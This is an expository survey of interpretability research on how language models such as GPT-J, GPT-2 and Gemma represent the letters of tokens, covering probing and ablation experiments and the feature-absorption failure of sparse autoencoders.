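People rarely mention the letters in a word, because any reader can see them. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) compares spellings to common-sense facts, which are also too obvious for most people to write down. On this view, ordinary text gives a model very little information about the letters in words, so the model should need a long time to learn them.

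To study this, they built an artificial language whose longer tokens are random strings of a single length, either four, six or eight characters. They trained models with 10 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 19 tasks. Seven tasks involve whole words, such as reversing their order. The other twelve require letters. One is to delete every r, which turns "Strawberries are red and sweet." into "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet." Since "Stawbeies" isn't in the vocabulary, the model has to write it one character at a time, which requires the letters of the original token.

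The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens, and in some settings it never came. When Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the models didn't learn the letters at all in 750,000 training steps. Models that also received each token's characters learned early at every vocabulary size, so the obstacle was the lack of information about which letters each token contains.

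Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it was entirely correct. If a model has to produce 30 letters and gets each one right 90% of the time, about 4% of its answers are perfect, but if it gets each one right 99% of the time, about 74% are. Steady improvement on single letters can so look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but they cite earlier work in which the curves for less strict measures turned at the same points.

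Models trained on natural text learn something about letters much sooner. In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at many stages of training. They briefly trained each copy to answer whether a string of one to six letters occurs in a given word, using examples from only 200 words. Copies with random weights did no better than always giving the same answer. Regardless of model size, scores began to rise between 64 million and 1 billion tokens into training, within the first 1% of the total.

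The models learned suffixes early and soon levelled off, which fits the idea that they can infer letters from grammar. They learned word beginnings later, and the larger models improved most on these. The 1-billion-parameter model ended with an F1 score of 97 for the first letter of a simple word, but only 77 for letters in the middle. Ciaccio and colleagues also found that meaningful parts such as prefixes and roots were easier for the models in words made of several tokens than in words made of one.

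The two results are compatible because recognising that "ly" is in "quickly" is much easier than rewriting a sentence letter by letter. A model can learn some spelling early and still need far more training before it can spell reliably.

### The percolation model

Cosma and colleagues explain the timing with a theory from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024). Percolation is the study of how separate clusters in a network join up as the number of links grows. In this theory, the network links entities, such as "man", "lawyer" and "telephone", to properties, such as "walks", "stoic" and "rings". Each time the training text combines an entity with a property, the network gains a link.

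Suppose the text says that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. "Lawyer" and "stoic" are not directly linked, but a path connects them through "walks" and "man". The theory assumes that a model can follow such paths and infer that a lawyer may be stoic. "Telephone" is linked only to "rings", so no path connects it to "stoic".

The theory predicts a sudden change because of the way clusters grow. With E entities and K properties, let p be the probability that any given link is present. An entity has about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE other entities. Two steps therefore lead from one entity to about p²EK others. If this number is below 1, the chains soon die out and the clusters stay small. If it is above 1, each round reaches more entities than the last, and one cluster spreads through much of the network. The threshold is:

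p = 1/√(EK)

The threshold is about √(EK) of the EK possible links. Once training has supplied this number, the model can suddenly infer many combinations it has never seen.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by training a small model on an artificial language with 900 entities and, in the standard version, 18,000 properties. They then varied the number of properties, K. The model began to match properties to entities correctly at a point proportional to √K, as predicted. It learned to put scrambled sentences in order at a point proportional to K^1.5, which they couldn't explain.

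In Cosma and colleagues' version, the tokens are the entities and their characters are the properties. For a vocabulary of V tokens with k characters each, the number of training steps before the jump should be proportional to √(Vk). Quadrupling the vocabulary should double this delay, and doubling the characters per token should multiply it by about 1.4. Between their smallest and largest vocabularies, 256 and 32,768 tokens, the delay should grow about elevenfold. When they divided the training steps by √(Vk), the jumps coincided.

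Cosma and colleagues conclude that learning a token's letters is the same kind of learning as learning a concept's properties, but the match in timing is not enough to show this. In the original theory, the jump happens because the model can infer missing links from known ones. Cosma and colleagues' tokens are random strings, so knowing that two of them begin with q doesn't help the model predict their other letters. The model has to learn every letter of every token separately, and the theory no longer explains why the delay should follow a square root. In real vocabularies, by contrast, tokens such as " walked" and " walking" share both letters and meaning.

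### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used small models and little text. NanoGPT's 66.7% is well below the length-matched scores of GPT-2 and GPT-J. NanoGPT and GPT-2 have the same number of layers and the same embedding length, so size can't explain the gap between them. Differences in training text or tokenizer probably do. Whatever gives GPT-J its additional knowledge may have had little effect in nanoGPT.

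Explicit spellings are the main candidate explanation, because their effect could grow with the amount of text. Suppose the web spells out a given token once in every billion tokens. A training text of 13 billion tokens would then contain 13 examples, and one of 10 trillion would contain 10,000. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they didn't control for word lists and similar material, and that larger models may rely on other clues. To measure how much explicit spellings contribute, researchers would have to remove them from a large training text and train a large model on the rest, which none of these studies did.

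Liu and colleagues trained T5, an older Google model, on the spellings of 10,000 words and tested it on others. For the largest version, accuracy on rare words was 65% when the encoder (the part that reads the input) was frozen and 90% when the whole model was trained. On the most common words, it rose only from 66% to 68%. Rare words are made of short tokens that also occur in the training words, but common words are mostly single tokens that don't. So training on the spelling of one token did little to help the model spell another. If large models also learn spellings token by token, the web has to spell out most of their vocabulary, or partial clues such as alphabetical lists have to fill the gaps.

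GPT-3's mistakes suggest that partial clues help. In the blog post's test, which covered about 60% of its vocabulary, GPT-3 spelled roughly 85% of the tokens correctly. Many of the misspellings had the right beginning and ending, and many sounded right when read aloud, such as "Nickson" for "Nixon". Such errors are easier to explain if the model learned partly from rhymes and other text about pronunciation than if it only memorised spelled-out words.

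## Does the model use its knowledge of a token's first letter?

Probes can detect from GPT-J's embeddings whether a token contains a given letter, but GPT-J does badly when asked directly. MW and JB prompted it for a single Y or N in response to questions such as whether " peace" contains the letter g. It tended to answer Y to everything and did little better than guessing, although it could often spell the same tokens. MW and JB suspect spelling is easier because the model writes one letter at a time and can build on what it has already written.

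The first letter is a better test case because GPT-J can name it in one step. The prompt gave two worked examples and ended with, for example, 'The string " peace" begins with the letter'. GPT-J's next token was the correct letter for 96.7% of the tokens tested.

### First-letter directions in GPT-J

For each of the 26 letters, MW and JB trained a linear probe to pick out the tokens that begin with it. The probe's weights, one for each entry of the embedding, define a direction in the same space. To guess a token's first letter, they compared its embedding e with each direction p by cosine similarity:

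cos(e, p) = (e · p) / (|e| |p|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The letter with the greatest similarity was correct for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens, whereas always answering "s" would be right for 9%. As with the other probes, the test included the tokens used to train them.

The two success rates are close, so the researchers suspected that GPT-J uses these directions itself. The similarity is weak evidence, since any two good methods will have similar scores, and these two mostly failed on different tokens. A better test is to change the embedding and see whether the answer changes.

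### Subtracting the first letter

Let p be the direction for the token's own first letter. The altered embedding is:

e′ = e − k (e · p / p · p) p

The term after the minus sign is the part of the embedding that lies along p, multiplied by a scale k. Setting k = 1 removes that part, so the cosine similarity with p is 0. Setting k = 2 reverses it, and larger values push the embedding further away from p. MW and JB put the altered embedding into the prompt in place of the token and asked GPT-J for the first letter again. The table shows how often GPT-J and the method of picking the most similar direction were each wrong.

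| k | GPT-J wrong (%) | Most similar direction wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged) | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 97.5 |

Removing the first-letter component entirely (k = 1) had almost no effect on GPT-J. One reason is that an embedding usually has a slightly negative similarity with the directions for all the other letters, so a similarity of 0 with the correct direction is still the highest of the 26. At k = 2, the similarity with the correct direction is also negative, and GPT-J begins to make many more mistakes.

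At k = 2, 91% of the wrong answers were other letters of the same token. If a token has five other distinct letters, a random wrong answer would be one of them only a fifth of the time. The researchers also raised k in steps up to 29 for about 1,000 tokens and noted the first new answer for each. It was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, the third in 24.3%, the fourth in 10.7%, and a letter not in the token in only 13.7%. For " hatred", the answer changed from H to A at k = 2, and for " racial" it changed from R to C at k = 8.

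After the direction for the correct first letter, the directions most similar to a token's embedding often belong to its later letters. The embedding may therefore contain several of the token's letters, with less weight on the later ones, so that the next letter becomes the strongest when the first is suppressed. MW and JB consider this decline across positions their most striking result, but they don't explain it.

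GPT-J must also have other ways of finding the first letter. On average, it kept answering correctly until k was about four times the value at which the most similar direction stopped being the one for the correct letter. For " contact", it still answered C at k = 29. A probe finds one direction that separates the tokens well, but the model may use several directions to identify the same letter, and removing one would leave the others intact.

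### Does the token keep its meaning?

A large enough change to an embedding could destroy it, so MW and JB asked GPT-J to define 189 of the altered tokens, all whole words for which its first-letter answer had switched to the second letter. In almost every case, GPT-J could still define the word well past the value of k at which it stopped identifying the first letter. It still defined " hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility at k = 10. By k = 20 the definition was circular ("a feeling of hatred"), and at k = 40 it was about "a person who is not a member of a particular group". The margin was narrower for "write": GPT-J stopped identifying the first letter at k = 14, and its definition was already partly circular at k = 30.

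Pushing embeddings far enough in random directions also produced such meaningless definitions, so the loss of meaning seems to come from the distance moved, not from the loss of first-letter information.

They then did the reverse and added the direction for a different letter. This is more convincing than subtraction, because general damage to the embedding can't explain why GPT-J gives the one letter that the researchers chose. In 300 trials, it named the new letter 94% of the time. Most failures involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probe vectors are the shortest, and the success rate rose to 98% when all the added vectors had the same length. The result depends strongly on that length:

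| Length of added vector | GPT-J names the new letter | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost never | mostly accurate |
| 0.61 | 98% | some become inaccurate |
| 1.21 | about 100% | many lose their meaning |

The average embedding lies at a distance of 1.0 from the mean of all embeddings, so even the middle setting is a large change. At that setting, GPT-J gave M as the first letter of " body" and still defined the word correctly, but adding the V direction to "artisan" changed its definition to someone who lives in a rural area and works in the fields. GPT-J's answers thus depend on the first-letter directions, though changing the letter sometimes changes the meaning too.

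### The acronym circuit in GPT-2

These experiments change the input and observe the output, but they do not show which parts of the network carry the letter between them. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) traces this path for a task that also depends on first letters. GPT-2 Small was given prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next token should be "L". The acronyms were built from random nouns, so the model could not have memorised them. On average, the correct letter scored 2.22 higher than the best wrong one, which makes it about nine times as likely.

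GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Eight of the 144 heads form the circuit (the numbers give the layer and the head, both counted from 0):

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 | copy the initial of the next word to the position where the model writes the acronym |
| 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | pass information about the previous word's initial on to the next word |
| 5.8 (with 8.11 and 10.10) | carries that information on to the acronym |

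The evidence comes from activation patching. In one set of runs, García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the word whose initial the model had to predict next, for example from "Lender" to "Tandem", and copied internal vectors from the altered run into the original one. In the early layers, the vector at the word's initial mattered most, and replacing it lowered the score difference by up to 5 points. From layer 8 on, the vector at the end of the prompt mattered most. Four attention heads, which all attend from the end of the prompt to the initial, had a clear effect for all three letters of the acronym. The MLPs had no relevant effect.

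In other runs, changing the letters already written, such as "CK" to "BJ", also reduced performance considerably, and by more than changing the earlier words did. The heads apparently use those letters to find the next word. When the model writes the first letter, it has no earlier letters to use and relies more on word order. It seems to infer the order partly from how strongly each word attends to the start of the text.

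As a final check, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over all the prompts. With only the eight circuit heads intact, the model did as well as the full model, or slightly better. This shows that the eight heads are enough to choose the right letter, but not why the model writes an acronym in the first place, because all the prompts called for an acronym and the averages still contained that information.

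The choice of words is a more serious limitation. Every noun in the test splits into a bare capital letter and a remainder, such as " C" and "ane". The initial is already a separate token, so the heads only have to turn " C" into "C". García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried made-up words, but built them the same way. The circuit shows how GPT-2 moves a letter that it has received as a token. If "Chief" is a single token, a model abbreviating it also has to extract the C from that token, which this experiment doesn't test.

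### Causal evidence from newer models

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B with ordinary verbs such as "break" and "hide". They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. They grouped latents in neighbouring layers that were active on the same tokens, then looked for groups that affected the answer.

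One group corresponds to the request for a first letter. When Deng and colleagues asked Gemma for something else, such as the past tense of "understand", they switched off the group for that request and amplified the first-letter group. Gemma then gave the verb's first letter in 81% of cases. The same procedure never produced a correct synonym, antonym or past tense when those were the target. However, the test covered only eight verbs (32 cases), and the researchers chose the amplification strength on those same cases.

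This group makes the model give a first letter but doesn't determine which one. The letter has to come from the verb, and replacing one verb's latents with another's changed the answer to the new verb's first letter in 57% of cases. Some failed attempts to make Gemma give the past tense of "sink" instead of that of "break" or "hide" produced "sought" and "slid". This suggests that the latents chosen for "sink" may partly stand for words that begin with s.

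Switching off the first-letter group had a similar effect to the subtraction in GPT-J. For "break", single letters, including K, E and A, still ranked high among the possible answers, so the model apparently still had access to the word's other letters.

Hiraoka and Inui had LLaMA3-8B spell tokens while they switched off the 100 neurons (individual units inside the MLPs) with the most influence on each letter position. Accuracy fell only modestly when they switched off neurons tied to the first or second letter, and more for those tied to later letters. They conclude that the model takes the first letter mainly from the embedding and relies more on context for later ones. However, they also found more influential neurons for the first letter than for the third, so accuracy may also have fallen less for the first letter because more of its neurons were still working.

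Unlike the GPT-J experiments, neither study adds or removes the direction for a particular letter. Research on individual first-letter latents, which the next section covers, comes closer to doing this.

### Why is the first letter easier?

When spelling tokens, all four models that Hiraoka and Inui tested got the first letter right for more than 94% of tokens and did worse on later letters. This was true even of Amber-6.7B, although a probe could not predict the first letter well from its embeddings. There are several possible reasons why the models do better on the first letter, but there is little evidence for most of them.

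Alphabetical lists are the only one of the four explanations below that has been tested, and the test was indirect. The probes that Kaushal and Mahowald trained on GPT-J detected first letters only slightly better than second letters. But those probes tested whether a token contains a letter anywhere, so a model could learn from lists that "peace" begins with p and still show little advantage for first letters.

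Knowing the first letters of words helps a model predict acronyms and initials. A model that has read "Chief Executive Officer" can predict "CEO" from the first letter of each word, and the other letters don't help. The GPT-2 circuit shows that a model learns to use this pattern, but it doesn't show that the model learned the first letters of whole-word tokens from acronyms.

Capitalisation is a weaker explanation by itself. It changes only the first letter, but if " peace" and " Peace" are both single tokens, a model can learn to match them without knowing any letters. However, 381 of the 6,775 common nouns that García-Carrasco and colleagues started from split into a single capital letter and one more token when capitalised. To write one of these nouns at the start of a sentence, GPT-2 has to predict the first letter as a separate token, which it rarely has to do for the second letter.

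Next-token prediction may favour learning first letters in other ways too. After "an", for example, the next word probably starts with a vowel, so it helps to know which tokens do. But this only requires separating vowels from consonants, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends more on sound than spelling ("an hour", "a university").

None of these explanations would make the last letter easy to predict, yet Acharya and colleagues' linear probes predicted it about as well as the first. Tokens shared between training and test words may have inflated that result. Grammatical endings could also explain it, in which case the first and last letters would be easy to predict for different reasons. The tokenizer's merge rules probably don't explain the first letter, at least when it follows a space, because Sato and Sasano found that the rules gave no information about it there.

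The effect of split capitals would be fairly easy to test. If splitting matters, the first letter of " cane" should be easier to read from its embedding than the first letter of an equally common word whose capitalised form is a single token. Testing the role of lists or acronyms would require training a model on text without them.

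## Why do sparse autoencoders miss first letters?

To train a first-letter probe, a researcher has to decide in advance to look for first letters and label every token, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers hope that each of the autoencoder's latents corresponds to one concept the model uses, and some latents seem to stand for first letters. But a latent that is active on most words beginning with S may be inactive on " short", even though the model can identify its first letter.

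### From a vector to a few latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately, on the vectors from one layer of a language model. It turns a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, h, and then rebuilds x from that list. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic version, here in simplified notation:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in h belongs to one latent, which is active if its number is above zero. The encoder E determines which latents are active and how strongly. The decoder D holds one direction for each latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training minimises this loss:

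loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, and every active latent adds to it. Some newer versions have no penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of active latents. Researchers describe either kind of autoencoder by its width (the total number of latents) and its L0 (the average number active on a token).

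It is hard to tell whether a latent accurately tracks a concept, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. Researchers usually look at the texts on which a latent is most active. This can reveal activations that don't fit the supposed concept, but not the cases the latent misses. With first letters, a researcher can check the latent on every token in the vocabulary, and use a linear probe to measure how much first-letter information can be read from the model's activations.

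### Letter latents in Gemma 2

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 2B in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They used autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then left the letter blank for a new word, such as " dog". They took the residual-stream vector at the new word, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and tested the probes and the autoencoders on the rest.

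For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a few. They also tried k-sparse probing, which first trains a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. It then keeps the k latents with the largest weights and trains a new probe on those alone. With k = 1, this gave nearly the same results as comparing directions.

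None of the autoencoders matched the linear probe's F1 score. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active per token. When L0 was low, the letter latents had high precision but low recall. Nearly all the tokens that activated the S latent began with S, for example, but the latent failed to activate on many other tokens that did. When L0 was high, recall was high and precision was low. The best average F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as z did best at the lowest L0, however, so no single setting was best for every letter.

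Some of the misses are harmless because another latent covers the rest of the letter. In one autoencoder for layer 0, the letter L has two latents, and inspecting them shows that one is for lowercase and the other for capitals. Researchers call this feature splitting. K-sparse probing can detect it because the F1 score rises sharply when the probe can use a second latent. For L, the second latent added about 8 points, and each further latent added less than 1. Chanin and colleagues count a latent as part of a split if it adds more than 3 points.

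### What happens on " short"

In an autoencoder for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 score of 81. In a sample prompt full of S words, it is active on all of them except " short". The active latent there is 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, including "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on " short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction of " short" as latent 6510 adds for those words.

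To see whether the model uses this S component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and let the model finish the prompt. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that only the chosen latent changed. Their measure was the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25:

m = score(S) − average score(other letters)

Switching off latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When the S component was removed from latent 1085's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer therefore depends on the S component, not on whatever else the latent encodes about the word.

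This is consistent with the GPT-J experiments, where removing the first-letter component from an embedding changed few answers. Because m is a difference between scores, it can fall a long way before another letter scores higher than the correct one.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and giving the latent for a randomly chosen letter its usual activation. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best autoencoders shifted much of the probability to the new letter on average, but some tokens switched completely and others did not change at all. Absorption may explain some of the failures, since setting a latent to zero has no effect if it was already zero.

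### The absorption measure

Chanin and colleagues call this pattern feature absorption: a specific latent takes over the direction of a general one, which falls silent. To measure how often it happens for a given letter, they follow these steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, including any that result from feature splitting.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
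3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much m would fall if each active latent were switched off.
4. Count the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S tokens, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the last step. The rate is then 6%, and the other 90 misses have some other cause or fail the strict criteria.

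Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in autoencoders that were wider or had a lower L0, and it varied greatly between letters.

They consider these rates underestimates. The measure misses cases where several latents share the S component or the main latent is only weakly active. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma's 26. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer, so changes at the original token no longer affect it.

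### Why sparsity rewards absorption

A simplified example with two features shows why training leads to this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about an S word other than " short", it gives the vector s, while " short" gives s + w. The table compares two ways for two latents to encode these vectors.

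| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, encoder direction | s | s − w |
| Latent 1, decoder direction | s | s |
| Latent 2, encoder direction | w | w |
| Latent 2, decoder direction | w | w + s |
| Activations on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on " short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the absorbed version, latent 1's activation on " short" is (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, and latent 2 alone supplies the correct vector, w + s. Both versions reconstruct every word perfectly, but the activations on " short" add up to 2 in the first version and 1 in the absorbed version. Since the sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum, the absorbed version has the lower loss.

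There are also versions in between. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, so that latent 1 has the encoder direction s − δw and latent 2 the decoder direction w + δs. If " short" occurs with probability p and other S words with probability q, the average sum of activations is:

p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ rises, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that training favours full absorption whenever p is above zero. The conclusion depends on one feature implying the other. If " short" could occur without starting with S, latent 2 would add an S component where there was none, and the reconstruction would be wrong.

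The proof allows latent 2's decoder direction to grow longer as it absorbs s. Many autoencoders keep these directions at length 1, in which case latent 2 needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to produce w + s. This is still less than 2, so the conclusion holds.

An experiment tested this argument by training autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. If the general feature also varied in strength, its latent stayed weakly active as a correction, with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1 in one example. Absorption also appeared in a version that had no sparsity penalty and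 kept only the most active latents, where absorption frees a place for another latent.

This also explains the effect of width. The "starts with S" latent can lose " short" only if the dictionary has a latent for that word, and a wider dictionary has room for more such latents. In the extreme case Karvonen and colleagues describe, an autoencoder with unlimited width and one active latent per token could reconstruct its input perfectly without explaining anything.

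### Autoencoders that try to prevent it

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, penalized absorption during training. They ordered the latents and required the first few to reconstruct the vector on their own, then a larger group that included them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

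Suppose the smallest group in the example above contains latent 1 but not latent 2. If latent 1 is inactive on " short", this group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is |s + w|² = 2. If latent 1 is active, only w is missing and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the loss elsewhere by only λ, which is typically far smaller (0.00003 in the artificial test by Chanin and colleagues). This does not prevent absorption if both latents are in the smallest group, because latent 2 can then supply the missing S component there too.

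Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia-160M. They extended the first-letter measure to cover all layers and partial or shared absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores, though they reconstructed the vectors slightly less well than other types.

In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), each latent can have a parent, and it can be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2 Small, this design had about as much first-letter absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders, and both had less than TopK, a standard type with a fixed number of active latents. With a dictionary of only about 6,000 latents, the tree design did better than Matryoshka. A fourth type, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, reconstructed the vectors best but had more absorption than TopK. So good reconstruction is a poor guide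 to whether letter latents are complete. The tree design's drawback is that many of its latents are never active.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave each unit a group of six directions instead of one, and limited how many groups, rather than latents, could be active. They report full and mean absorption for first letters. Full absorption is the share of cases in which all of a letter's main latents are below a threshold and another latent explains much of the letter's representation. Mean absorption also counts partial cases.

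| Model | Autoencoder | Full absorption (%) | Mean absorption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 17.0 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Groups of directions | 4.4 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | Groups of directions | 8.7 | 11.3 |

The best autoencoder with single directions had 21.4% full absorption on GPT-2 Small. For Mistral's standard autoencoder, the wide gap between the two figures suggests that most absorption is partial, which the original measure would not count.

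Part of the improvement may come from how the groups work. The test treats each of a group's six numbers as a separate latent, but an active group passes on all six, with no pressure to set any to zero. This is the intended remedy, but it also makes a silent latent less likely by design. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, with the grouped version scoring 98.7% and TopK 99.6% on a scale where the model's original vectors score 100%.

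In the newer GPT-2 comparison, Matryoshka autoencoders had more full absorption than BatchTopK, a relative of TopK, which had the 21.4% rate. This contradicts the ranking in the other two studies. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Cao and colleagues also used GPT-2 Small. But they used a different layer and allowed 32 to 80 active latents per token, compared with 120 in the newer comparison.

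Small differences between autoencoders may also be due to chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench measures, but not absorption, which diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality. The audit trained four similar Matryoshka versions three times each, and on several measures a different version scored best in each of the three runs. The advantage of grouped directions on GPT-2 is probably real, since it is almost 13 points and the results varied by about 2 points or less across three training runs.

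### Does the result carry over to other concepts?

The sparsity argument applies beyond letters, whenever one feature implies another and the dictionary has a latent for the more specific one. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent activated on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

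Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in ten families of concepts in GPT-2 Small, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Mean absorption was 46.4% for the best autoencoder with single directions and 23.9% for the grouped version. These families may differ from first letters. When the researchers reduced the groups from six directions to two, absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4% for the families but only from 11.3% to 13.9% for first letters. Their explanation, which differs from the cause in the two-feature example, is that a concept such as the months of the year takes up several dimensions (in Mistral-7B, the months form a ring), so single latents can cover only parts of it.

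*HiPACE* offers a formula for when absorption should occur, but it uses the word for something else. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with a shared direction v and a smaller direction of size α for what is particular to each member. Suppose k members are present at once. An autoencoder with one latent for each member reconstructs the vector exactly, at a cost of λk, where λ is now a fixed price for each active latent. One with only a fruit latent pays λ once but loses the details, which adds an error of α²k. The single fruit latent is cheaper if:

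λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

In this case, the members lose their separate latents to the family's, whereas with first letters, " short" keeps its latent and the general one doesn't activate. The formula also doesn't cover first letters, because a token is only one word. With k = 1, the loss is λ for a latent representing the word and λ + α² for one representing the family, so the word's latent always gives the lower loss. In this setup, that latent's direction includes v, just as latent 1085 includes the S direction. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't predict the kind of absorption measured with first letters. They tested it on artificial data and on word families in Pythia-160M, not on letters. Their original measure for Pythia gave a correlation in the wrong direction, but one they developed afterwards gave the predicted pattern, including on families they had held back.

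Absorption may be especially likely with first letters, because a word's first letter never changes and large dictionaries contain many latents for single words. Most concepts have fuzzier boundaries. In another artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still activated when both features were present, but more weakly (0.67 instead of 1). A latent for a fuzzier concept might therefore activate too weakly in some cases instead of missing them entirely.

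Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about uses where a missed case matters, such as monitoring a model for bias or deception. The sparsity argument gives reason to expect gaps in latents for these concepts too. But there is no complete list of deceptive statements to check them against, as there is for words that begin with S, so we can't infer the size of those gaps from the first-letter rates.

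### Is the gap in the autoencoder or in the model?

Gemma represents the first letter of " short" even though latent 6510 doesn't activate on it, since the linear probe can detect the S in the same vector and the model can name the letter. The absorption rate also changes with the autoencoder's width and sparsity even when the model stays the same, so at least part of the pattern must come from the autoencoder.

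A single latent could in principle do as well as the probe. A basic latent is active when a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold, which is also how a linear probe classifies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that one such latent can pick out a concept exactly if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from everything else. But they point out that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this latent. For first letters, training favors the absorbed version because it has a lower loss.

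It is less certain that the model itself has a single "starts with S" direction that it adds to every S word. The two-feature example assumes this, but the probe would find a direction that separates S words even if the model had several, as GPT-J seems to. Perhaps the model learned a single direction for " short" that happens to point partly along the S direction. Then latent 1085 would describe the model correctly, and there would be no separate S feature for it to absorb. The best evidence against this is that " short" has about as much of the S direction as other S words do, as expected if the model adds the same component to all of them. However, that comparison covers only one word in one layer.

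Absorption may also help explain a result from Deng and colleagues. When they replaced one verb's latents with another's in Gemma, the first letter in the model's answer often changed too. If a verb's own latents have absorbed its first letter, replacing them would also replace the letter, even if none of them seemed to represent a letter.

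## How does a model spell a token out letter by letter?

A model spells out a token one letter at a time, and its input for each new letter includes the letters it has already written. Hiraoka and Inui studied this process in the four models whose embeddings they had probed.

Hiraoka and Inui's prompt gave three examples, "hello : h e l l o", "world : w o r l d" and "orange : o r a n g e", followed by a single token, such as "libert", and a colon. The model had to continue with "l i b e r t". They used the same tokens as in the embedding experiment, which make up 12% to 19% of each vocabulary. Some, such as "somew" and "immedi", are fragments of words. Hiraoka and Inui left out words made of several tokens because the split can reveal letters. For example, if "tokens" is split into "token" and "s", the last letter is already its own token.

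An answer counted as correct only if it matched the token's spelling exactly. By this measure, LLaMA3-8B scored the 94.41% mentioned earlier and Amber-6.7B scored only 58.86%, though each model had its own set of tokens. Accuracy fell with each successive letter, but all four models still got the fifth letter right more than 70% of the time.

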